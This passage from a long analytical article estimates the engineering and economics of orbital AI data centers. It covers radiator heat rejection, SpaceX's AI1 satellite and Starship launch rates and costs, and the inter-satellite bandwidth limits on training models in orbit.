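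Google's factor of eight implies that the panel on Earth receives an average of only 170 W/m², which is typical of a fairly cloudy place far from the equator. Anyone building a solar-powered data center on the ground would choose a desert, so 3–5 is the better multiplier for comparing the two options. The satellite also needs almost no batteries, which are the largest expense of off-grid solar power on Earth, and the multiplier doesn't include this advantage.

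### Getting rid of the heat

A data center on the ground passes its heat to air or water. A satellite can only emit it as infrared light, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

> heat emitted per m² of surface = εσT⁴

The temperature T is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is 1 for a perfect emitter and 0.92 for the white paint in Forethought's calculation. A flat panel emits from both faces but also absorbs sunlight and heat from Earth, so the net amount is:

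> net heat removed per m² of panel = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT_E⁴)

The paint absorbs a fraction α = 0.09 of the sunlight S, for which Forethought uses 1,366 W/m². The view factor F = 0.25 describes how much of the radiator's view Earth fills. Earth reflects a fraction a = 0.3 of the sunlight that hits it and emits infrared like a surface at T_E = 253 kelvins.

| Watts per m² of panel | Radiator at 20°C | Radiator at 40°C |
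|---|---|---|
| Emitted from both faces | 770 | 1,003 |
| Direct sunlight absorbed | −123 | −123 |
| Reflected sunlight absorbed | −9 | −9 |
| Earth's infrared absorbed | −5 | −5 |
| **Net heat removed** | **633** | **866** |

Removing a kilowatt of heat takes 1.6 m² of radiator at 20°C or 1.2 m² at 40°C, so the radiator is much smaller than the solar panels.

Forethought's calculation contains a small error in the term for Earth's infrared. White paint reflects sunlight but absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it, so the term should use the paint's emissivity of 0.92, as Turyshev's equation does, instead of 0.09. This correction raises the absorbed infrared from 5 to 53 W/m² and makes the required radiator 6–8% larger. Forethought also assumes that one face of the radiator points straight at the Sun. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun avoids 123 W/m² of direct sunlight, which more than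 offsets the correction. With both changes, the panel removes about 708 W/m² at 20°C and 941 W/m² at 40°C.

### How warm the radiator can be

A radiator emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly warmer one removes much more heat. Warming it from 20°C to 40°C raises its absolute temperature by 7% but the emitted heat by 30%. By Forethought's formula, a panel would remove 1,485 W/m² at 80°C and 3,208 W/m² at 150°C.

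The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler parts, so the temperature drops at every step from the chip through its package, the cold plate and the coolant to the radiator's surface. Forethought puts the practical limit for coolant at 40–60°C, because AI chips automatically slow down at around 83–85°C and the coolant is usually 15–25°C cooler than the chip. Gaalema and colleagues also arrive at 60°C for Nvidia's Rubin, although they assume a higher chip limit of 105°C and a larger temperature drop.

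Warm chips also waste electricity, because more current leaks through their transistors and they need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin would use 0.213 joules per token (the word fragment a language model produces at each step) with coolant at 45°C and 0.274 joules at 60°C, or 29% more. At 60°C, the satellite would therefore need 29% more solar panels for the same amount of AI work. It would also need a 7% larger radiator, because the warmer radiator emits only 20% more heat per square meter. These estimates extrapolate from a single operating point that Nvidia has published, so the best temperature could be somewhat higher or lower than 45°C, but they suggest that the radiator should run cooler than the chips allow.

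A heat pump could keep the chips cool and the radiator hot, but it would use extra power and add moving parts. Forethought concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

### Is cooling in space free?

An orbital data center avoids the water and chillers that many data centers on Earth use, but a vacuum is a good insulator, and the equipment that radiates heat away has to be launched. SpaceX advertises "readily available power and cooling in space" on the product page for its computing satellites, *STARMIND*. At the other extreme, Nishball and colleagues consider heat the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit.

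Skeptics often point to the International Space Station, whose radiators remove only about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, a kilowatt would take 77 kilograms of radiator, and a terawatt 77 million tonnes.

| Radiator | Heat removed per kg | Mass per kilowatt of heat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | 13 W | 77 kg | In use in orbit |
| NASA carbon-composite panels | About 90 W | 11 kg | Tested on the ground |
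| Turyshev's base case | 100 W | 10 kg | Assumption |
| Forethought, conservative (20°C) | 175 W | 5.7 kg | Estimate |
| Forethought, median (40°C) | 360 W | 2.8 kg | Estimate |

A new design could outperform the Space Station's radiators, which NASA designed in the 1990s, when nobody had a commercial reason to make them light. Their ammonia coolant leaves at about −40°C, and warming the radiators to 20–40°C would let each square meter emit 2.5–3.3 times as much heat. The remaining factor of 5–8 in Forethought's improvement has to come from lighter construction. Forethought assumes carbon-fiber panels 1–1.5 millimeters thick and adds 50% to their mass for pumps and pipes, for a total of 2.4–3.6 kg/m².

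That is near the light end of the range of 2–10 kg/m² that Turyshev gives for radiators with their structure and protection against punctures. Turyshev's example uses 5 kg/m² and gets 12.5 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt of computing, two to four times Forethought's estimates. Part of the difference comes from adding 25% to the power for pumps, communications and losses. Turyshev also appears to count only one emitting face, and counting both would roughly halve the mass. But the example assumes a radiator at 77°C, which is too hot for current chips. At 50°C the same method gives 19 kilograms per kilowatt.

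Large radiators also have to survive years of impacts from dust and debris. If particles puncture a radiator φ times per square meter per year, the chance that an area A gets through T years without a single hole is:

> chance of no puncture = e^(−φAT)

Suppose one particle a year punctures each 1,000 m² of radiator, a rate chosen only for illustration. A 110 m² radiator would then have a 42% chance of at least one hole in five years, and a 2,500 m² radiator would average about a dozen. With a single coolant loop, one hole could end the mission. Designers therefore divide radiators into sections that shut off separately, and the extra valves and pipes add mass.

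Cooling would add substantial mass and cost, but it looks solvable. Radiators that only matched the performance NASA has already reached on the ground would weigh less than Starlink-type solar panels, which weigh 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of steady power. Radiators no better than the Space Station's would weigh 77 kilograms per kilowatt, over four times as much as the panels. Forethought estimates that this would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. The actual added cost would be higher, because launching the radiators alone would cost about $19 billion per gigawatt at that price.

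The Space Station's radiators are the only ones in the table that have flown. The figure of 175–360 watts per kilogram for light carbon-composite radiators will remain an engineering estimate until a satellite has run one at full load for several years. The upper half of that range leaves little mass for protection against punctures.

### SpaceX's AI1 satellite

The first large test may come from AI1, the initial satellite design for Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of orbital data centers. SpaceX presented the design in June 2026 and intends to launch two prototypes in early 2027. Musk said the satellite is much simpler than a Starlink satellite because it is mostly solar cells and needs laser links but no complicated antennas.

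Reported power figures for AI1 differ, partly because they measure different things and partly because the design has grown. SpaceX lists 120 kilowatts of average compute power and 150 kilowatts at peak. Quartz (2026) reports that the solar panels also produce 150 kilowatts. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) reports that in October Musk announced panels of more than 250 kilowatts.

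| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 70 m | Over 75 m |
| Solar panels | 150 kW | Over 250 kW |
| Average power | 120 kW of compute | 160–210 kW |
| Peak power | 150 kW of compute | About 250 kW, with help from batteries |
| Panel area at 250 W/m² | 600 m² | 1,000 m² |

The June figures are consistent if the panels supply the average load and batteries cover the peaks. Adding Turyshev's 25% for pumps, communications and losses to 120 kilowatts of compute gives 150 kilowatts, which is what the panels produce. That leaves no margin for the panels to age, unless 150 kilowatts is their output at the end of the satellite's life. If they start at 150 kilowatts and lose 8% a year, they will deliver about 100 kilowatts after five years.

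The October design leaves more margin for aging. Panels that start at 250 kilowatts would still deliver 165 kilowatts after five years at that rate, or 212 kilowatts if they lose only 15% in total. These figures nearly match the reported average of 160–210 kilowatts, so aging may explain why that average is below 250 kilowatts.

The satellite may have grown because of the choice of chips. Jin reports that each AI1 will carry an Nvidia rack with 72 Rubin processors. Gaalema and colleagues cite 1,800 watts per processor, so the processors alone would draw about 130 kilowatts, more than the June design could sustain.

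The radiator in the June design has an area of 110 m² and removes about 1,400 W/m², according to Tech Times. Multiplying the two gives 154 kilowatts, just enough for peak compute. SpaceX plans to keep the radiator "knife-edge to the sun", so it absorbs very little sunlight. With the corrected version of the formula above, the radiator's temperature would be:

- **120 kW of heat:** about 51°C
- **150 kW of heat:** about 69°C

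Chips can tolerate the lower temperature, but not the higher one for long. Short peaks might be acceptable because the coolant takes time to warm up. If SpaceX kept the same radiator for the October design, an average load of 210 kilowatts would heat it to about 98°C. Keeping it at 60°C would need a radiator of around 170 m².

SpaceX also gives AI1 an efficiency of 70 kilowatts per ton, below the 100 in Musk's merger statement. If this refers to the 150-kilowatt peak, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes. If its panels produce 91 watts per kilogram, Forethought's figure for Starlink V3, they would weigh 1.65 tonnes. The radiator would add 0.3–0.4 tonnes, leaving at most about 0.2 tonnes for the chips, structure, thrusters, batteries and laser links. Gaalema and colleagues estimate only 50 watts per kilogram for the same Starlink panels, which would make AI1's panels alone heavier than the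 whole satellite.

SpaceX therefore needs much lighter panels than it uses today. Forethought thinks a stripped-down silicon array could reach 189 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, the panels would weigh 0.8 tonnes and leave about a tonne for everything else.

### Combining the solar cells, chips and radiator

Another way to save mass is to build the whole data center out of identical flat panels, with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between. Gaalema and colleagues describe a panel 1.7 meters on a side that runs one kilowatt of computing. It weighs about 9 kilograms, or 3.1 kg/m².

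The back of the panel is a vapor chamber, a thin sealed box containing a little water. The water evaporates at the chips, spreads as vapor, condenses on the cooler parts of the box and returns through a wick. This spreads the heat over the whole panel without pumps or long pipes. The panel also shades its own radiator, since the back always faces away from the Sun. For each square meter, the heat balance is:

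> 367 W from computing + 80 W leaking from the solar cells + 12 W from Earth = 459 W

The radiator is as large as the solar array, so it can reject the data center's heat while staying cool. At 35°C, a single radiator face with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 460 W/m². A cooler radiator keeps the chips cooler, which makes them more efficient.

The mass estimate depends on parts that nobody makes yet. Gaalema and colleagues assume custom versions of every component, including cells that combine silicon with a thin layer of perovskite, a newer solar material, and convert 27% of sunlight to electricity at 70°C. Their figure of 2.9 m² per kilowatt includes no margin for aging. At a loss of 8% a year, a panel of that size would deliver less than 0.7 kilowatts after five years.

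The startup Sophia Space is developing flat tiles on the same principle. Google's current design has separate panels, chips and radiators, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect mass production to lead eventually to satellites that integrate all three, much as smartphones came to combine many functions on one chip.

### Stringing satellites on a tether

Bargatin and colleagues save structural mass by designing the data center as a vertical chain of thousands of small nodes, several kilometers long for 2 MW and tens of kilometers for 20 MW. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the lower end, while the orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the chain stays taut by itself. Cables under tension can be much lighter than a rigid frame, which has to resist buckling.

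Each node produces about 2 kilowatts from two round panels 3 meters across. The panels form a shallow V, so if the node turns away from the Sun, the pressure of sunlight turns it back. In a simulation of a 0.1-gram micrometeoroid hitting a chain of 1,001 nodes, the disturbance spread along the chain within two hours and left nodes only about 0.05° off target.

The estimated mass of a node, about 10 kilograms or 5 kilograms per kilowatt, is very optimistic. The panels weigh 2 kilograms and the radiator 5, leaving 3 kilograms for processors, memory, coolant and a shield of water and aluminum about 2 centimeters thick. The radiator measures 2 by 3 meters, so it would have to weigh about 0.8 kg/m², a third or less of Forethought's estimate. But a radiator at 40°C could be less than half that size, so 5 kilograms may still be achievable.

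The designs differ most in how much margin they include:

| Per kilowatt of computing | Solar panels | Radiator | Mass of both | Allowance for aging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, conservative | 8.1 m² | 1.6 m² | 23 kg | 34% |
| Forethought, lighter | 7.1 m² | 1.2 m² | 11 kg | 34% |
| Turyshev | 5.6 m² | 2.5 m² | 29 kg | 15% |
| AI1, June version | 5.0 m² | 0.9 m² | Not published | Unclear |
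| Gaalema and colleagues | 2.9 m² | The same 2.9 m² | 8 kg | None |
| Bargatin and colleagues | 7.1 m² | 3.0 m² | 3.5 kg | None |

The lightest designs are the least tested. Tethers up to 31.7 kilometers long have flown in low orbit, but none carried thousands of computers. AI1 more closely resembles existing satellites, and the early prototypes should show whether its panels and radiator come near the advertised figures.

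### Scaling up to a terawatt

On Forethought's assumptions, a terawatt, or a billion kilowatts, would take:

> panels: 8.1 m² × 1,000,000,000 = 8.1 billion m² = 8,100 km²
>
> radiators: 1.2–1.6 m² × 1,000,000,000 = 1,200–1,600 km²

The panels would cover about the area of Crete, less than a fifth of the land that off-grid solar power on Earth would need. Solar farms need more land partly because they have to leave space between rows of panels.

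Forethought's panel and radiator areas are for a terawatt of total power. At that size, the panels and radiators would together weigh 11–23 million tonnes, and rockets would also have to lift the rest of each satellite. If the terawatt is IT power alone and the satellites need another 25% for everything else, the panel area rises to about 10,000 km² and the radiator area to 1,400–2,000 km².

Providing a terawatt would take 8.3 million AI1 satellites of the June design, or roughly five to six million of the October design. The million satellites in SpaceX's license application would provide 0.12–0.21 TW.

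The panels would have a rated power of 1.6 TW when new, more than two years of current world production. If satellites last five years, maintaining a terawatt would take 0.32 TW of new panels every year, almost half of what the world makes now. Solar manufacturers have expanded quickly before, but radiators are a harder manufacturing problem, because a terawatt would need 230–320 km² of new ones every year and no factory mass-produces anything similar.

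## Counting the rocket launches

Three quantities determine how many flights an orbital data center needs: the satellites' mass per kilowatt, their lifetime and the rocket's payload.

> flights per year = installed capacity × mass per kilowatt ÷ (satellite lifetime × payload per flight)

### Mass per kilowatt

In his merger statement, Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of compute per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought's lighter panel and radiator designs weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt before adding any computers.

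Servers built for the ground are too heavy for this target. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 processors, weighs about 1.36 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, which works out to about 11 kilograms per kilowatt. A satellite could do without much of the steel. Forethought assumes a 54% cut in server mass in its most optimistic scenario, which would bring the rack down to about 5 kilograms per kilowatt.

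| Kilograms per kilowatt | Light satellite | Heavy satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 8.4 | 17.6 |
| Radiators | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Servers | 5 | 11 |
| Structure, thrusters, batteries, laser links | 2 (assumed) | 10 |
| **Total** | **18** | **44** |

The heavy total comes from Forethought's conservative scenario, in which radiators make up 13% of the satellite's mass (5.7 ÷ 0.13 = 44). The 10 kilograms for structure and other parts is the remainder. In Forethought's slow scenario for the growth of orbital computing, 1,095 flights deliver 4 GW. At 150 tonnes a flight, that is 41 kilograms per kilowatt, which is close to the heavy total.

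SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton for its AI1 satellite equals 14 kilograms per kilowatt at peak power, or 18 at the average power of the June design. Only the untested designs by Gaalema and colleagues (9 kilograms) and Bargatin and colleagues (5 kilograms) meet Musk's target. About 18 kilograms per kilowatt seems a reasonable goal for the first mass-produced satellites, and reaching 10 would require another generation of lighter hardware.

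### From mass to flights

With a five-year satellite life, holding a terawatt in orbit takes 200 GW of new satellites a year. At Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt and 150 tonnes a flight:

> 200,000,000 kW × 10 kg/kW = 2 million tonnes a year
>
> 2,000,000 tonnes ÷ 150 tonnes = 13,333 flights a year, or 37 a day

The same launch rate would build the first terawatt in five years. Heavier satellites, a smaller payload or a longer life change the result in proportion:

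| Mass per kilowatt | Mass per year | Flights per day | With a 10-year life | With a 50-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | 2.0 million tonnes | 37 | 18 | 110 |
| 18 kg (AI1, average power) | 3.6 million tonnes | 66 | 33 | 197 |
| 41 kg (Forethought, slow scenario) | 8.2 million tonnes | 150 | 75 | 449 |

SpaceX's goal of adding 100 GW a year would take 18–75 flights a day, half the number in the third column. Adding a terawatt a year would take 183–749 a day, five times the number in that column.

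Making satellites last longer saves fewer launches than the table suggests, because chips keep failing. If 9% fail each year, an average of 80% still work over a five-year life and 65% over a ten-year life. Keeping a terawatt of chips working then takes about 250 GW of new satellites a year if they last five years and 154 GW if they last ten. Doubling the lifetime therefore cuts launches by 38% instead of 50%, and leaves the operator with much older chips.

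SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025. It can carry about 17 tonnes when its booster lands for reuse, so those flights lifted less than 3,000 tonnes. Maintaining a terawatt in orbit would require launching about 700 times that mass each year using Musk's figure, or 2,700 times using Forethought's.

### Starship in December 2026

All of these plans depend on Starship, SpaceX's new two-stage rocket. The Super Heavy booster lifts the upper stage, called the ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again.

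Starship has made a lot of progress since Forethought's report in May:

- **July 24:** Flight 13 released the first Starlink V3 satellites on a suborbital path. The booster made a hard splashdown, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).
- **September 28:** Flight 14 reached orbit, a first for Starship, and released 26 satellites (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026)).
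- **November 13–14:** Flight 15 released another 26 satellites and circled Earth 14 times. After 22.5 hours, the launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time, as Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, reports.

SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on Flight 15 too, but a fuel alarm diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico. The company caught boosters on three earlier flights and has reflown two of those boosters, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026).

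No ship has flown twice. Musk said the one caught in November might be able to fly again after several weeks of refurbishment (凤凰网, *马斯克：星舰42号飞船翻修数周后或可复飞*, 2026). A few days later, he said it would go on display instead (Wall, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*, 2026).

The heat shield is the main doubt about rapid reuse. In July, Dan Rasky, who had studied heat shield materials at NASA for nearly four decades, called the current design a "dead-end" for missions that need full and rapid reuse (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). After inspecting the caught ship, Musk said its shield was in good condition overall. Both could be right, because Rasky's objection is about flying again quickly with little repair work. SpaceX can only answer it by flying the same ship many times.

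### How fast launches would have to grow

The last two gaps between Starship flights were 66 and 46 days. One flight every 46 days is about eight a year. If that rate doubled every year, it would reach 13,333 flights a year in about eleven years and 54,667, the number for Forethought's heavier satellites, in about thirteen. Falcon launches rose from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling about every 22 months. At that pace, Starship would need about twenty years to reach even 13,333 flights a year.

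Musk is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030. That would require the number of flights to grow nearly sixfold every year for four years. Those launches would carry enough satellites to add 150 GW a year if the satellites weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, but only 37 GW if they weigh 41 kilograms per kilowatt.

The number of ships depends on how quickly each one can fly again. Forethought assumes one day between flights in its fast scenario and six in its slow one. At 37 flights a day, SpaceX would need 37 ships with a one-day turnaround and about 220 with a six-day one. At 150 flights a day, it would need 150 and 900 ships, respectively.

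Ships also wear out. SpaceX has discussed building about one new ship a day. At that rate, each ship would have to last 37 flights to sustain 37 launches a day, or 150 flights to sustain 150 launches a day. The most-used Falcon booster in Forethought's data has been reused 33 times, and boosters return at much lower speeds than a ship coming back from orbit.

### The payload so far

Forethought's 150 tonnes is a planned payload. Each of the last two flights carried 26 satellites, which weighed roughly 50 tonnes together, assuming about two tonnes each. A test flight need not carry a full load, so this is only a minimum for what the rocket can lift.

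Plans for refueling in orbit also indicate how much Starship can carry. A NASA safety panel estimated that a Moon mission would need about 22 refueling flights. Musk says V4, the next version of Starship, will cut this to five or six by carrying over 200 tonnes of propellant per flight (凤凰网's *马斯克公布SpaceX星舰V4细节* (2026)). If both estimates are for about the same amount of propellant, the panel assumed only 45–55 tonnes per flight. It may have allowed for fuel boiling off in orbit, so the rocket's actual payload could be higher.

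Wall (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship, already the largest rocket on Earth* that V4's ship will be about 70 meters long, up from 52 meters now, and hold over 60% more propellant. If each flight carried 200 tonnes of cargo, the number of daily flights would fall from 37–150 to 27–112.

A rocket can carry less to a dawn-dusk orbit than to an ordinary low orbit. Rockets usually launch eastward to gain speed from Earth's rotation, but a launch to a near-polar orbit, such as the dawn-dusk orbit, does not get this boost. The difference is about half a kilometer per second, which might reduce Starship's payload by a quarter. Projections based on the payload to an ordinary low orbit are therefore too optimistic.

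### Launch sites and US limits

Forethought puts the current US limit at 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 150 tonnes, these launches could add 2.2 GW of compute a year at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or 0.5 GW at 41 kilograms per kilowatt.

The Texas site accounts for 25 of the 145 launches, according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). The FAA, which licenses US launches, is starting a review of SpaceX's proposal to raise the Texas limit to 100 and later to 456. If the FAA approved all 456, the national total would rise to 576, about 4% of the flights needed for a terawatt based on Musk's mass figure.

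Most of the Texas flights could not serve the dawn-dusk orbit anyway. The FAA notice gives initial launch directions between 40° and 115° from north, and the direction limits how far the orbit can tilt from the equator:

> cos(tilt) = cos(latitude) × sin(launch direction)

From Texas, at 26° north, a rocket launched on a heading of 40° reaches an orbit tilted by 55°. A sun-synchronous orbit needs a tilt of about 98°, and changing the tilt that much after launch would use up most or all of the rocket's payload capacity. SpaceX's license application for its computing satellites also includes orbits tilted by 30°, which rockets can reach from Texas, but satellites in those orbits need more panels and batteries than those in sun-synchronous orbits.

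A planned site in Louisiana would be much bigger. SpaceX would invest $100 billion in a spaceport there that could handle over 10,000 launches a year, according to *SpaceX to build world's largest spaceport in Louisiana* (Szondy, 2026). Aviation Week's *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship* reports that the site will have ten launch and landing complexes and that construction should start in 2027. To reach 10,000 launches a year, each complex would have to launch a rocket about every nine hours. At that pace, keeping a terawatt in orbit would take 14–55 complexes.

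The FAA has also proposed a rule that would let it waive requirements of 13 federal laws for launches. Johnson (2026) points out in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* that the agency's projections range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. Even the top of that range is below the 13,333 flights a year in Musk's case.

### How reuse lowers the launch price

An expendable rocket has to recover its whole construction cost in one flight, while a reusable one spreads the cost over many. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million and a ship $30 million:

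> cost per kg = (booster cost ÷ its flights + ship cost ÷ its flights + operations) ÷ payload

| Flights per booster / ship | Construction cost per flight | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 / 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 t | $228 |
| 10 / 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 t | $93 |
| 25 / 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 t | $51 |
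| 50 / 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 t | $32 |
| 100 / 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 t | $19 |

The first ten flights bring most of the savings. After about 25, operations cost more than construction, so the lowest prices depend on cheaper inspections and repairs. If operations stayed at $5 million a flight, launching on a rocket that flew 100 times would still cost $39 per kilogram.

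Payload matters just as much. At 50 tonnes a flight, the cost per kilogram would rise from $93 to $280 with ten uses, and from $19 to $58 with 100 uses.

Propellant and ground operations set a lower limit on the cost of a launch. Forethought estimates $900,000 per launch for 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, and $1.1 million for ground operations. Together these come to $13 per kilogram with a 150-tonne payload, or $10 with 200 tonnes.

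The table leaves out the cost of failed launches. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a full Starship carries 15 MW of servers, worth about $490 million at the B300 prices used earlier. If one flight in 100 failed, the expected loss of servers alone would be $4.9 million per flight, or $33 per kilogram. A launch price below $20 per kilogram is therefore of little use to a data center company unless the rocket is also very reliable.

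### Today's price and Google's forecast

Launch customers now pay about $1,500 per kilogram, according to Forethought, and small customers who share a rocket pay several times as much. The table shows costs for a rocket's owner. SpaceX could charge outside customers far more than that as long as no competitor's costs are close to its own. Google would pay the market price to launch its satellites, while SpaceX would pay roughly its own cost.

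Google bases its forecast of launch prices on past prices instead of the rocket's design. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's launch price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. They project a price of $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s if the trend continues.

At that rate, the price would fall from $1,500 to $200 after nine doublings of the total mass launched, which is about 500 times the total so far. Reaching $50 would take fifteen doublings. Starting from today's price, the learning curve looks unlikely to lead to $200 by the mid-2030s unless launches grow enormously. Google's trend relies on large price cuts from SpaceX's early years, and SpaceX has since raised the Falcon 9's list price while launching far more mass.

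Full reuse could still cut launch costs more suddenly than a learning curve would predict. By Forethought's figures, launching on a Starship that flew ten times with 150 tonnes each time would cost less than half of Google's $200 per kilogram. It seems plausible that SpaceX's own cost could reach around $100 per kilogram by the early 2030s if ships can fly again within weeks. Prices below $50 per kilogram depend on a payload and a repair cost that SpaceX has not yet demonstrated.

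### Fuel

Each Starship flight burns roughly 980 tonnes of methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane makes up about 22% of the propellant, and the rest is oxygen from the air.

| To hold 1 TW in orbit | At 10 kg/kW | At 41 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 13,333 | 54,667 |
| Methane per year | 13 million tonnes | 54 million tonnes |
| Share of world gas production | 0.4% | 1.8% |
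| Share of world trade in liquefied gas | About 3% | About 13% |

The world produces roughly 3 billion tonnes of natural gas a year, enough to fuel the launch of a terawatt into orbit. Launching a terawatt every year would burn 2–9% of that gas. Supplying liquefied gas near the launch sites is a bigger concern, because it requires new pipelines and cooling plants.

The satellites also produce much more energy than the rocket burns. The methane in one flight contains about 13.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a 150-tonne cargo provides 15 MW of compute:

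> 15 MW × 43,800 hours in five years = 657 GWh

That is 48 times the energy in the methane, which the satellites match after 38 days. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the cargo produces 160 GWh, or 12 times the methane's energy, and takes 155 days to match it. With a 50-tonne payload of these heavier satellites, the ratio would be about four. These ratios exclude the energy used to build the satellites and liquefy the propellant.

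### Rival rockets

Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes to low orbit and has a reusable booster. At the end of June 2026, Blue Origin was still planning the rocket's return to flight, according to a headline on the page of Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). A larger version could lift more than 70 tonnes, perhaps from 2027.

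Blue Origin worked on a reusable upper stage from 2021 to 2025 but shelved it. If the hardware weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, keeping a terawatt in orbit with the current New Glenn would take about 44,000 flights a year, each with a new upper stage. SpaceX discards an upper stage on every Falcon flight and used 165 in 2025.

China's Long March 9 is designed to carry 150 tonnes, as much as Forethought assumes for Starship, but Forethought expects its first flight between 2030 and 2033. Europe, Japan and India have no comparable programs. SpaceX took three and a half years to get from Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, to its first catch of an upper stage. If Long March 9 has a reusable upper stage and China's engineers take as long, they would first recover one between 2033 and 2037.

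## Deciding which AI work can run in orbit

Which AI work could move to orbit depends largely on how many chips must work together, because rockets deliver separate satellites. A single satellite can hold a complete model and use it to answer users' questions. Training a large model is harder to move because it takes thousands of chips connected by very fast links. Radiation, failed chips and the connection to the ground also matter.

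### Why training needs faster links than inference

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, and the largest models have a trillion or more. During training, many servers each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the text. After each step, every server has its own corrections to the parameters, called gradients. The servers average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, to keep the copies identical. The next step can't start until they finish.

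Inference doesn't change a model's parameters, and each user's request is independent of the others, so a server with a complete copy of the model can answer requests without communicating with other servers. The 72 Rubin processors planned for each of SpaceX's AI1 satellites have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which leaves ample room for users' conversations.

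Training the largest models takes tens of megawatts, according to van Berkel, and the power required grows 2.2-fold each year. A 50 MW training run would need more than 400 satellites built to AI1's June design, all exchanging gradients at every training step.

A network's bisection bandwidth is the total rate at which one half of its machines can send data to the other half. Training depends on this rate because the gradients it averages come from both halves.

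### A gigawatt on the ground and in orbit

Van Berkel compares a 1 GW data center on the ground with a constellation in orbit. Both have 8,000 nodes of equal computing power. Each node is a 120-kilowatt rack on the ground or a 100-kilowatt satellite in orbit. The racks use a Clos network, whose layers of switches provide many parallel paths between any two racks. The satellites have laser links only to their nearest neighbors, in either a flat 89 × 90 grid or a 20 × 20 × 20 cube. Extra links connect opposite edges of the grid, a layout called a torus.

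In the formulas below, N is the number of nodes, W is the number of links per rack (72) and B is the speed of one link. Like Starlink's, the satellites' links run at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

| | Ground | Flat grid in orbit | Cube in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for bisection bandwidth | ½ × N × W × B | 2 × N^(1/2) × B | 2 × N^(2/3) × B |
| Speed of one link | 100 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
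| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

The effect on a model with a trillion parameters follows from van Berkel's other assumptions:

1. Each step processes a million tokens and takes 6 operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 8,000 nodes can do about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, so the calculation takes 0.003 seconds.
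2. The all-reduce sends 12 bytes per parameter across the middle of the network, or 12 terabytes.
3. Sending 12 terabytes takes 0.0004 seconds on the ground, 1.2 seconds in the cube and 5.4 seconds in the flat grid.

The network on the ground is fast enough to keep the chips busy, but in orbit the chips would spend almost all their time waiting for data. Training would be about 400 times slower in the cube and 1,800 times slower in the flat grid. Van Berkel concludes that competitive training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two to three years and that even ten years looks optimistic.

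The result depends heavily on the assumed link speed and number of tokens per step. Google plans links of about 10 terabits per second (Tb/s), a hundred times faster than Starlink's. Developers often use more than a million tokens per step, which gives the chips more work between exchanges. Meta, for example, used up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model.

| Link speed | Tokens per step | Slowdown, flat grid | Slowdown, cube |
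|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 1 million | 1,800× | 400× |
| 100 Gb/s | 16 million | 110× | 25× |
| 10 Tb/s | 1 million | 18× | 4× |
| 10 Tb/s | 16 million | 1.1× | None |

These figures assume that the satellites can compute and exchange data at the same time. Common all-reduce methods send the data across the middle two or three times, which would slow the flat grid further. Still, the table suggests that van Berkel's result rules out training over today's Starlink links but not over much faster ones.

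Other obstacles would remain even with faster links. The 8,000 satellites would have to keep 32,000–48,000 laser beams on target, connect opposite edges of the cube past the satellites in between, and route data around failed satellites. Larger satellites would not solve the bandwidth problem. If each one had eight times the computing power, the cube would shrink to 10 × 10 × 10 satellites, and only a quarter as many links would cross its middle.

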